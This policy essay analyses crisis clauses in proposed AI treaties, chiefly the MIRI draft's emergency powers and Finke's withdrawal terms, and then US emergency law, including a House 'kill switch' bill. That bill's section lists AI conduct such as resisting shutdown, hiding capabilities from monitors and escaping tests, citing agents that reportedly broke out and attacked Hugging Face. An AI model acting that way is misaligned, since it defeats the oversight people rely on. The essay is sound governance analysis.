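# Verifiable triggers and automatic expiry for crisis clauses in AI governance agreements

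## What a crisis clause is and how it can be abused

A crisis clause suspends a limit in an agreement, or grants extra powers, when someone declares an emergency. About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain similar rules, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of *State of Emergency*. An agreement to limit AI development would need a crisis clause too, and whoever can declare the emergency could use the clause to escape the agreement's limits.

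Suppose two countries have signed a treaty that bars both from training AI systems above a certain size. In the second year, the president of one country publicly accuses the other of running a secret project in an undeclared data centre, which the other denies. The president invokes the treaty's crisis clause, declines to publish her evidence because it would expose her sources, and restarts training the same day.

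She may be right, sincerely mistaken, or making the story up because her own laboratories were ready to start. Other governments can't tell which for the first few weeks. Timing also favours her, because if inspectors clear the rival six months later, the new model will already exist.

The case is invented, because no binding international pause on AI development exists as of December 2026. Current efforts are looser. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Leaders at the United Nations called that month for pacing and coordination. Aguirre welcomed the calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) and asked for practical solutions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei listed steps that his company, the AI developer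 Anthropic, is taking voluntarily. Anyone drafting a crisis clause therefore has to work from draft treaties that no state has signed and from the record of emergency powers in other fields.

### The parts of a crisis clause

An *AI settlement* is a lasting agreement among states, or between states and developers, that limits how they build or use advanced AI. Its central limit may be a *development pause*, a binding halt or cap on training more capable AI systems. The treaty in the example is a settlement, and its size limit is the pause.

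The crisis clause in such a settlement needs a *trigger*, the condition that must hold before anyone can use the clause. In the example, the trigger might be that another party is running a prohibited training project. Nobody can observe that directly, so people have to judge whether the trigger holds from an *indicator*, a quantity or event they can observe, such as the electricity a warehouse draws or a shipment of chips that never reached its declared address.

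*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the little-studied conditions for loosening or ending a cap on AI training. It finds that the easier a condition is to verify, the less accurately it generally tracks the real risk. The same trade-off accounts for much of the difficulty in choosing emergency triggers. Inspectors can check whether an undeclared site holds more than a thousand chips, but that may have little to do with danger. A trigger such as "a rival is close to superintelligence" describes the danger well, but the parties would argue about whether it had been met.

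The *declaring body*, the person or institution that decides whether the trigger holds, has to settle that argument. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* points out that however precisely a constitution defines its conditions, some actor must still decide whether they are present. In the example the president decides for herself, which makes hers a *self-judging clause*. The chapter lists the questions that every set of emergency rules must answer, and they apply to AI almost unchanged: what conditions justify an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that the measures are legal, who wields the powers, and what those powers are.

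The pause needs a measurable limit, and the usual candidate is a limit on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of that limit. Nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained, but developers can estimate its training compute in advance and inspectors can check it. Training the most advanced systems also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

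Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what once took 10²⁴. Their draft restricts research partly for this reason. If the restrictions don't fully work, a secret project needs fewer chips every year, and the evidence for an accusation like the president's gets weaker.

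### Escaping the limits, or keeping the powers

The president in the example wants to get out of the pause. An *override* is the use of a crisis clause to do what the pause otherwise forbids. One way a state can abuse the clause is by inventing or exaggerating an emergency to get an override. The temptation is probably greatest for the state with the best laboratories, because it gains most from a head start.

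Whoever enforces the pause can also abuse the clause. After an incident, a settlement might grant *expanded enforcement powers*, which let enforcers inspect sites normally closed to them, seize chips, sabotage a project or strike a data centre. Enforcers may invent an emergency to obtain these powers, or keep them by refusing to acknowledge that a real emergency has ended. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids using such powers as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a regime.

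Finke describes both pressures in a similar case, a cap that loosens once a condition is met. Companies with money at stake will try to meet the condition regardless of its purpose. Someone who wants the cap to stay has the opposite motive, and can stage AI incidents if the condition is a period without them.

Governments have repeatedly abused domestic emergency powers. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) assembled 853 declarations and identified 115 as unlawful, or roughly one in seven. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. The true rate of abuse could be higher, since the count might well miss leaders who exaggerated a threat but followed the prescribed procedure.

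Prolonging an emergency takes less effort than inventing one. A US Senate committee that reviewed federal law found 470 provisions delegating emergency powers to the president and four obsolete proclamations of emergency still in effect, according to the history site Bunk. Nobody had to lie to keep those four proclamations going, because they stayed in effect until someone ended them.

### Why leaving the clause out is unsafe

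A pause with no exceptions may not hold in a real emergency, because a government convinced that its rival is months away from a decisive AI system will probably act, whatever it has signed. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks its own security requires. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Without a crisis clause, a leader in that position can only keep to the agreement or abandon it.

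The British constitutionalist A. V. Dicey, quoted in Owens and Pelizzo's comparative study of executive power, wrote in 1908 that in times of tumult or invasion "the rules of law must be broken". Ministers should then ask Parliament for an Act of Indemnity, a law that makes the breach legal afterwards. A state that breaks an AI treaty has no such parliament to turn to, only the other parties, who may well conclude that the pause is over and resume training themselves. If the state uses a crisis clause instead, it can at least remain under a duty to report what it is doing, let inspectors in and return to the limit on a known date.

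A crisis clause also matters before any crisis, because a government that knows it can lawfully respond to cheating has less reason to refuse to sign. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. Finke makes the related point that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them less sovereignty.

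Even if a treaty has no crisis clause, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state, under strict conditions, to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks that an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories in AI is a likely candidate for such a change. A lawyer for the other side would answer that people foresaw this before anyone signed. Without a crisis clause, the two sides would have to argue about this during the crisis.

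One argument against crisis clauses draws on the *supreme-interest withdrawal clause*, which many treaties contain and which lets a state leave when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke would omit even this clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, because withdrawals from nuclear and missile treaties have proved so contentious. That objection concerns leaving for good, so it has less force against a clause that suspends one limit for a few weeks. It also doesn't address the case of the two countries, where the suspected cheat has signed the agreement.

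### False alarms and missed alarms

A declaring body can err by declaring an emergency that isn't real (a *false alarm*) or by failing to declare a real one (a *missed alarm*).

Missed alarms have happened under treaties with working inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that a handful of states without nuclear weapons ran secret weapons programmes while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and subject to its standard inspection agreements. Those agreements were not designed to find secret facilities, which the programmes usually relied on. One explanation experts offer, on thin evidence, is that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to spot hidden sites and report them. Given this history, the president's suspicion in the example is not far-fetched. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)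 lists 28 candidate ways of checking compliance with limits on AI research, and groups those for catching covert projects separately.

Reducing false alarms tends to increase the number of real crises missed, because both depend on how much evidence the declaring body demands. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites pick out 100 unexplained industrial sites in a year, and two of them house secret training projects. A loose test, such as one that flags any unusual use of power, might catch 90 percent of the real projects and wrongly flag 10 percent of the innocent sites. That would produce about ten false alarms and two real finds a year, so about five alarms in six would be false. If a stricter test flagged only 1 percent of the innocent sites but caught only half of the real projects, false alarms would fall to about one a year, and one of the two secret projects would go undetected.

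Better information can reduce both errors together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the idea of "secondary verification", which means more expensive and more reliable checks that governments use only after the first monitors raise an alert. For example, they could send inspectors or go through a facility's logs. In the made-up case, the low bar would flag about twelve sites, which inspectors could visit, though they could not visit a hundred. These checks take time, and there might not be enough of it in a *fast takeoff*, a rise in AI capability too quick for ordinary institutions to keep up with.

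The evidence required should also depend on what action the alarm permits. An unnecessary inspection inconveniences the site's owner and may expose some secrets. An unnecessary override can restart the race, because the accused rival knows it was innocent, sees its competitor training, and now has its own reason to resume. An unnecessary strike could start a war. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence before a *provisional measure*, a short, limited action allowed before anyone has fully checked the evidence, and much more before anyone resumes training or uses force.

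### Three safeguards

An *observable trigger* is meant to stop invented emergencies by tying the emergency to indicators that outsiders can check. If the treaty in the example had required thermal images of the undeclared site and records of missing chips, the president would have had to produce or forge them, and other governments could have examined a forgery. Constitutions apply this safeguard loosely. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a typical modern constitution names about two kinds of event that can justify an emergency. By 2017 about a quarter of constitutions with emergency rules listed "general danger", which excludes little.

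Facts that outsiders can check still need interpreting, and a government that wants to resume training will interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favor. *Independent declaration* deals with this by giving the decision, or a veto over it, to someone other than the party that will use the power. In 2017 the head of state could declare an emergency under 81 percent of the constitutions with emergency rules, while 56 percent required another body to approve the declaration, up from 44 percent in 1950. Some evidence on whether such approval helps is discouraging. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be only because an extra requirement gives governments one more rule to break. The correlation doesn't establish the reason, but it is grounds for not assuming that a formal veto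 will restrain a leader who is prepared to ignore it.

A *fixed term* guards against emergency powers that outlast a real emergency. The power ends on a set date unless someone acts to renew it, which is known as *automatic expiry* or a sunset. In republican Rome, a state of emergency lapsed after six months. The share of constitutions that combined a time limit with legislative approval for any extension rose from just under 19 percent in 1979 to 35.9 percent in 2017. A fixed term is much less effective against an override than against an enforcer who refuses to give up emergency powers. If the president's laboratories can finish their training run in ninety days, a ninety-day limit doesn't constrain them, so the trigger and the declaring body have to stop her before the run starts.

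## Crisis clauses in proposed international AI agreements

The most complete draft of an international pause agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop work towards superintelligence. The second version, which Scher and colleagues released on 17 November 2025, spreads its emergency powers across articles on training, chips, inspections and withdrawal, with no separate article on emergencies. A reader has to find each power and check what triggers it, who declares it, how long it lasts and who reviews it.

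Two bodies, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), hold most of these powers. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and makes new decisions only by consensus. Below it, the CTB tracks chips and monitors training under a Director-General. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them, and either Council member can veto a CTB decision.

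| Power | Trigger | Who declares | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change training, chip-cluster or research limits at once, III(4)(d)(i) | Inaction "poses a security risk" | Director-General | 30 days, unless the Council approves the change | Council; either member can veto |
| Pause a training run or a class of runs, IV(2)(e) | Monitoring shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour | CTB | Until the CTB considers training safe | Either Council member can veto |
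| Move chips without the usual 14 days' notice and approval, V(6) | "Safety or security reasons" | The state moving the chips | No stated limit | CTB, afterwards |
| Halt production at a chip factory, VI(2) | Tracking of the new chips is missing or infeasible | CTB, in effect | Until the CTB accepts the tracking | Either Council member can veto |
| Switch off AI chips, VII(3) | Available checks cannot rule out prohibited use | CTB | No stated limit | Either Council member can veto |
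| Inspect a suspected site, X(3) | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | Council, by consensus | One inspection; at most 20 a year in any country | No separate review |
| Demand extra monitoring or surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions, XI(3) | The Council finds a violation | Council, by consensus | No stated limit | No separate review |
| Take "Protective Actions", up to military force, XII | "Credible evidence" of prohibited work towards superintelligence | Any member state, alone | Until the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the target verifiably gives up its chips, or the acting state decides the threat has passed | Council, afterwards |
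| Withdraw, XV | A state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | The withdrawing state | Permanent, after 12 months' notice | Nobody reviews the decision; the CTB and Council members oversee removal of the chips |

Nearly all the clauses in the table tighten or enforce the pause, so a state that wants to override the pause because a rival is cheating has almost no clause to invoke.

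### Limits that one official can change

Under the proposed treaty, the Director-General can immediately change three things: the limits on training compute, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires the agreement of both the United States and China. A blog post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team instead describes these changes as effective for thirty days unless the Council objects. That wording requires opponents to act to stop a change, and it omits the approval that the treaty text requires for the change to last beyond thirty days. The treaty text is the version to copy when reusing the provision.

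The end date is the best part of this power. The trigger is much weaker, because almost any bad news about AI could mean that inaction poses a security risk, and the draft includes no indicator for determining whether it does.

The wording covers any change, so a Director-General could also raise the training limit for thirty days, although the drafters presumably had stricter limits in mind. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, more than 250 times the normal limit, and the resulting model would still exist after the permission expired.

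It is unclear whether a Council member could block an urgent change on the first day. One paragraph gives each member a veto over CTB decisions in general, and according to the drafters' notes, the body's rapid decisions are subject to it. But the paragraph on urgent changes mentions the veto only in connection with renewal. A lawyer could argue either way, and the dispute might first arise during an emergency. Limiting the urgent power to tightening rules would remove most of the danger.

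The problem with orders to pause training, by contrast, is that they have no end date. A vague trigger such as "worrisome" behaviour is easier to accept for these orders because they can do little irreversible harm. If an order was no longer justified, an American or Chinese laboratory could ask its own government to veto it, but an Indian or French laboratory would have to persuade one of those two governments to do so on its behalf.

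A state must normally give fourteen days' notice and wait for the CTB's approval before moving chips. In an emergency it can move them first and notify the CTB and the Council "as soon as practicable". The state decides for itself whether it has an emergency, so the exception is a small self-judging clause. Fire or war could make such a move necessary, but a government could also use the exception to keep chips out of inspectors' sight for a week.

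### Force on one state's judgement

Article XII of the draft allows a single member government to sabotage an AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre if there is credible evidence that a state or any other actor is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a country that never signed. The action must be necessary and proportionate. States should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the attacking state decides whether that exception applies.

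When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It doesn't have to publish its evidence, so the president in the earlier example, who would not expose her sources, could comply in full and other governments still couldn't check her story. Those governments also promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action.

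The draft makes the trigger somewhat easier to check. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could verify from outside the developer's facility. It therefore presumes that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser has to show that an illegal training run took place but doesn't have to show what the developer intended.

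That presumption is broad enough to cover a company that ran slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP to build a better translation system, and only the proportionality requirement would protect the company from attack. If the Director-General used the urgent powers to cut the limit tenfold, a run that was legal the day before could also become presumptive evidence of a superintelligence project.

Ending an attack may be harder than starting one. The acting state can stop whenever it decides the threat has passed. Otherwise, the attack ends only if the coalition certifies that the target has ceased the prohibited work, or someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips. If the CTB is responsible for certification, a Council member that launched the attack could apparently veto the certificate and so prolong its own emergency powers.

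### What the vetoes block

Suppose the United States disables a Chinese data centre under Article XII and China complains that the evidence was worthless. The Council reviews the attack and can impose the measures in Article XI if it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. But the Council acts by consensus, and the draft does not require members to step aside when their own conduct is at issue. The United States could therefore block a finding against itself, as could China if it had carried out the attack.

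Washington and Beijing can each block a finding that they misused Article XII, but a smaller state such as Britain cannot block a finding that the two make jointly against it.

The consensus rule also blocks milder responses, and that may be worse for peace. If the president led one of the two Council members and her suspected rival led the other, the rival could withhold consent both to an inspection of the undeclared site and to a finding that it broke the training limit. If she asked the Director-General to raise the limit so that her laboratories could keep up, the rival would try to veto that too. To withdraw, she would have to wait a year and give up her chips. An attack is the only strong response she could begin immediately and alone, so the rule makes a frightened government more likely to choose the most dangerous option in the treaty.

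The draft eases this problem a little. The CTB must pass everything it learns to both governments, each of which runs its own verification effort. Members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, and not to hide prohibited work from them. They also promise asylum to whistleblowers. These provisions would give the president better information about her rival, but they would not give inspectors access to the undeclared site.

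### Why the drafters allow fast action

Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for letting one official rewrite the limits overnight. Training methods usually improve gradually, but some inventions bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. After another jump of that size, a run of about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the prohibition threshold, could produce what had previously taken 10²⁴. Two governments might take months to negotiate a lower threshold, and by then someone could have trained the model.

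Their case for force starts with the danger of anyone, anywhere, creating even one superintelligence, which they regard as comparable to the danger of a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a treaty that catches only most violators has failed. Their draft also leaves existing chips in service, under monitoring, because people benefit from them, so a state that decided to break out of the treaty would already have its equipment, and others would have little time to stop it.

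Similar agreements often leave force unmentioned. The drafters included it because they think an explicit threat deters better, and because a written power can carry limits. States have attacked weapons programmes without any such article. The drafters cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges and was reportedly an American and Israeli operation, and the air strikes that both countries carried out on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also give an accused state only days to answer a complaint, hoping that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council to rule.

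The argument for speed is strong where the measure is reversible. A mistaken thirty-day cut in the training limit would set some companies back a month. With military force, a state may need to act before a review, but it could still be required to hand over its evidence the next day to someone who can rule against it. Article XII does not require this. It relies instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and lawyers have long disputed how far that right covers pre-emptive attacks.

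### A draft with majority voting

A related text shows that the vetoes are a choice. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its articles with the MIRI draft, including nearly identical provisions on force and withdrawal. Its Executive Council has fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats by right, and the other ten are elected for two-year terms.

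The Director-General has the same urgent powers for the same thirty days. The Council decides whether a change continues by consensus or, if it reaches none within 24 hours, by a majority of those present and voting. A majority can also order an inspection or find that a Protective Action was unjustified. The Council reports on each such action to a conference of all the parties, where every state has one vote.

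Under these rules, the president would get her inspection if seven other members agreed with her, even if her rival objected. The rival could likewise get a ruling against her if she attacked. However, the quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so if no more than ten attended, six votes could extend an emergency change that binds the whole world.

It is unclear whether the United States or China would accept this. Scher and colleagues doubt that powerful states will join anything that conflicts with their security interests, and they defend their small Council as a reflection of where power over AI lies. They also expect fewer members to make faster decisions, which is plausible when the two agree. But a dispute between them is the crisis most likely to wreck the treaty, and in that case a body that can vote after a day is faster than one that can deadlock indefinitely. As a compromise, the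 small Council could handle ordinary business, with the accuser and the accused excluded from votes on their own dispute. Since they would be the Council's only two members, someone else would have to decide that dispute.

### Leaving with four months' notice or twelve

Finke's July 2026 proposal deals with emergencies mainly by letting members leave. The agreement, which he imagines between China and the members of NATO, would cap training compute for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which the cap could safely be loosened. If the parties still hadn't agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A member could also leave earlier, on four months' notice, by citing extraordinary events.

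Finke's five-year term makes governments less tempted to invent an emergency as the term nears its end. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, so a government that wants to leave must wait for an emergency or claim one. Under Finke's timetable, it can instead refuse to renew, but this gives a holdout considerable power over everyone else. Finke also warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race, and that lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

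Finke bases the four-month notice period on an emergency that would make a member leave. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement, until recently far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is twelve months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. Finke uses the shorter figure so that members at least have time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a survey of 86 international agreements.

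The calculation allows no time for detection. If a member learns of the site two months after construction begins, its notice period ends two months after the site opens. The outsider still has to train its model, which offsets some of this delay, but a builder who has seen the treaty would try to keep the site secret for as long as possible.

The four-month figure also applies only to a cap near the current frontier. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run, and notes that construction could take less time if the agreement restricted smaller facilities. The MIRI limit is far lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI proposal, a thousand H100s would reach it in about twelve days, and they wouldn't need a new gigawatt site. An outsider that already had the chips could exceed the limit less than two weeks after a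 member gave notice of withdrawal.

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a departing state must use the twelve months before it leaves to help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterward. It must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines to a Council-approved place outside the country or make them permanently inoperable. It also remains exposed to attack under Article XII after it leaves, so withdrawing doesn't restore its freedom to train AI.

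Finke's four months protect a departing member by letting it respond before an outsider overtakes it, whereas MIRI's twelve months protect the remaining members by giving them time to disarm the one that leaves. The two periods reflect a disagreement about whether it helps to build advanced AI first. If a responsible government can build it more safely than the outsider, or can use its lead to hold the outsider back, a year's delay could be disastrous. Scher and colleagues think that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, so a member that races to beat the outsider adds a second danger. They would instead stop the outsider by denying it chips and, if that failed, by using force.

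Each notice period has a weakness. Under Finke's, a state whose laboratories were ready to start could exaggerate an outside threat, wait four months and train legally. MIRI's depends on a departing state surrendering its most valuable equipment, and a state angry or frightened enough to leave may refuse. If the United States or China withdraws, it also keeps its Council veto during the notice year, including over where its chips go. MIRI mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the American and Chinese governments permanently disable each other's chip clusters, but leaves them out of the text. Such switches would make withdrawal much harder to exploit, but they would also create another emergency power, and a false alarm could destroy a country's computing capacity within hours.

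### What the United States and China have agreed

Existing diplomacy is a long way from crisis clauses of this kind. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan but left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry announced that week that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington, both governments confirmed that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. ABC News reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

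ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two announcements used different terms. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese State Council described a channel for "AI incidents". The governments probably meant the same thing, but a treaty would have to resolve the difference. In the MIRI draft, superintelligence means a machine that could destroy humanity, so a hotline reserved for incidents involving one might be used only once, because the first such incident could destroy humanity.

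The September agreement does almost nothing as a crisis clause. It sets no limits that could be suspended and grants no power to inspect, so there is little to abuse. It also lacks a public trigger. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. By mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the difficulty to institutions. It argues that approval by the leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds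 and authorise a response.

A communication channel could still be valuable before any treaty exists. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the steps governments could take now, and put secure communication in the second of five stages towards their full agreement. This is meant to keep one side from mistaking a rapid AI advance for preparation for an attack. In the example of the two countries, the accused government could use the line to offer an explanation or a site visit before the president restarted training.

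The next exchange was due by November. The most visible result came on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

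Neither commitment has a published test for whether it has been broken. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that the incident channel is working.

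## Who can declare an AI emergency under national law

An international body can order a halt to a training run, but it has no police to enforce the order. A government has to do that under its own law, and it could use the same legal powers without a treaty. These powers raise the same four questions as the powers in the MIRI draft: what triggers an emergency, who declares it, how long it lasts and how it is reviewed.

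As of early December 2026, the United States has no statute for stopping an AI system in an emergency. Officials have relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, export controls and AI companies' cooperation.

### The Defense Production Act

Title I, the strongest part of the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and direct how they allocate materials, services and facilities. He can use these powers as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise get it without badly disrupting the civilian market. The president makes all these findings himself, so the trigger is self-judging.

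The simplest way to use the Defense Production Act against an AI developer would be to make the company serve the government before its other customers, according to an analysis by the national security law website Lawfare. President Biden had already relied on the Act to make developers report large training runs, so a company would struggle to argue that it doesn't cover AI. Stopping a training run would be harder to justify under a law meant to increase production. A president might try to allocate the company's chips to other work, which would have much the same effect. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump maintains the Act and other existing laws are enough to control AI, but that experts warn nobody has tested them on the most advanced models.

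The government has already threatened to use the Act to loosen a developer's safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). He wanted the company to drop limits on how people could use its Claude models, Bloomberg Government reported in *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). The Pentagon then punished the company by other means. A federal district court found those measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Drafters who count on the Act to enforce a pause should expect some presidents to use it to loosen safeguards instead.

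The term "national defense" excludes very little. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas capacity was essential to national defense, and in October his administration planned to use the Act's funding to lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Those subsidies come from Title III, which has its own conditions, but Title I depends on the same broad term.

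A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the president declares the first two himself and a member of his cabinet declares the third. Presidents also tend to renew national emergencies for years.

Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and has done so at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. But in 1953 it let four of the original seven titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The Act's authorisation also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025.

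Recent renewals have been short. In December 2025 Congress moved the Act's expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), which notes that certain provisions are exempt from expiry. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December, in one sentence of the text posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

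The Act therefore remains in force on 5 December, with six days left. In late November Congress still had to agree on a further funding bill by the day the Act expires, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Congress could easily attach a one-sentence extension of the whole Act to that bill without examining how a president has used it. If Congress does nothing, most of the Act's powers will lapse. The expiry date applies to the statute, and Title I sets no time limit on an individual order.

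### The shutdown bill

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. Lieu's office described the target as a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Law360 referred to systems "deemed capable" of such harm (*Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Both descriptions suggest the Secretary of Homeland Security could act on a prediction of harm.

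The draft that Lieu posted is narrower. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred, and the phrase "catastrophic harm" doesn't appear. A covered incident can be any of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, caused by conduct that the developer or operator did not intend
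- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Outsiders can count deaths and estimate financial losses, though they may disagree about the causes. To establish concealment, they would need the developer's logs. The definition of loss of control is so loose that it could cover a shopping assistant that learned to recommend the most expensive products.

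None of these events counts if it happens in structured testing. This exclusion might cover an attack that the sponsors themselves cited, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were still being tested, while the Secretary could have argued that the test ended when they escaped.

The bill sets no standard of proof. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. An order must be proportionate to the incident but needs no end date, and the Secretary has no duty to lift it once the danger passes. The Secretary must also update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year, and so would partly set the scope of the Secretary's own power.

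A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider the order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI, would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

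Even if it passed, the bill would be of limited use for enforcing a development pause, because it covers companies that sell access to their systems and would not cover a secret laboratory with no customers. The bill went to a House subcommittee and will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

### Government by request and by directive

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for assessing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on this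 arrangement expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so it gives no official the power to stop a release.

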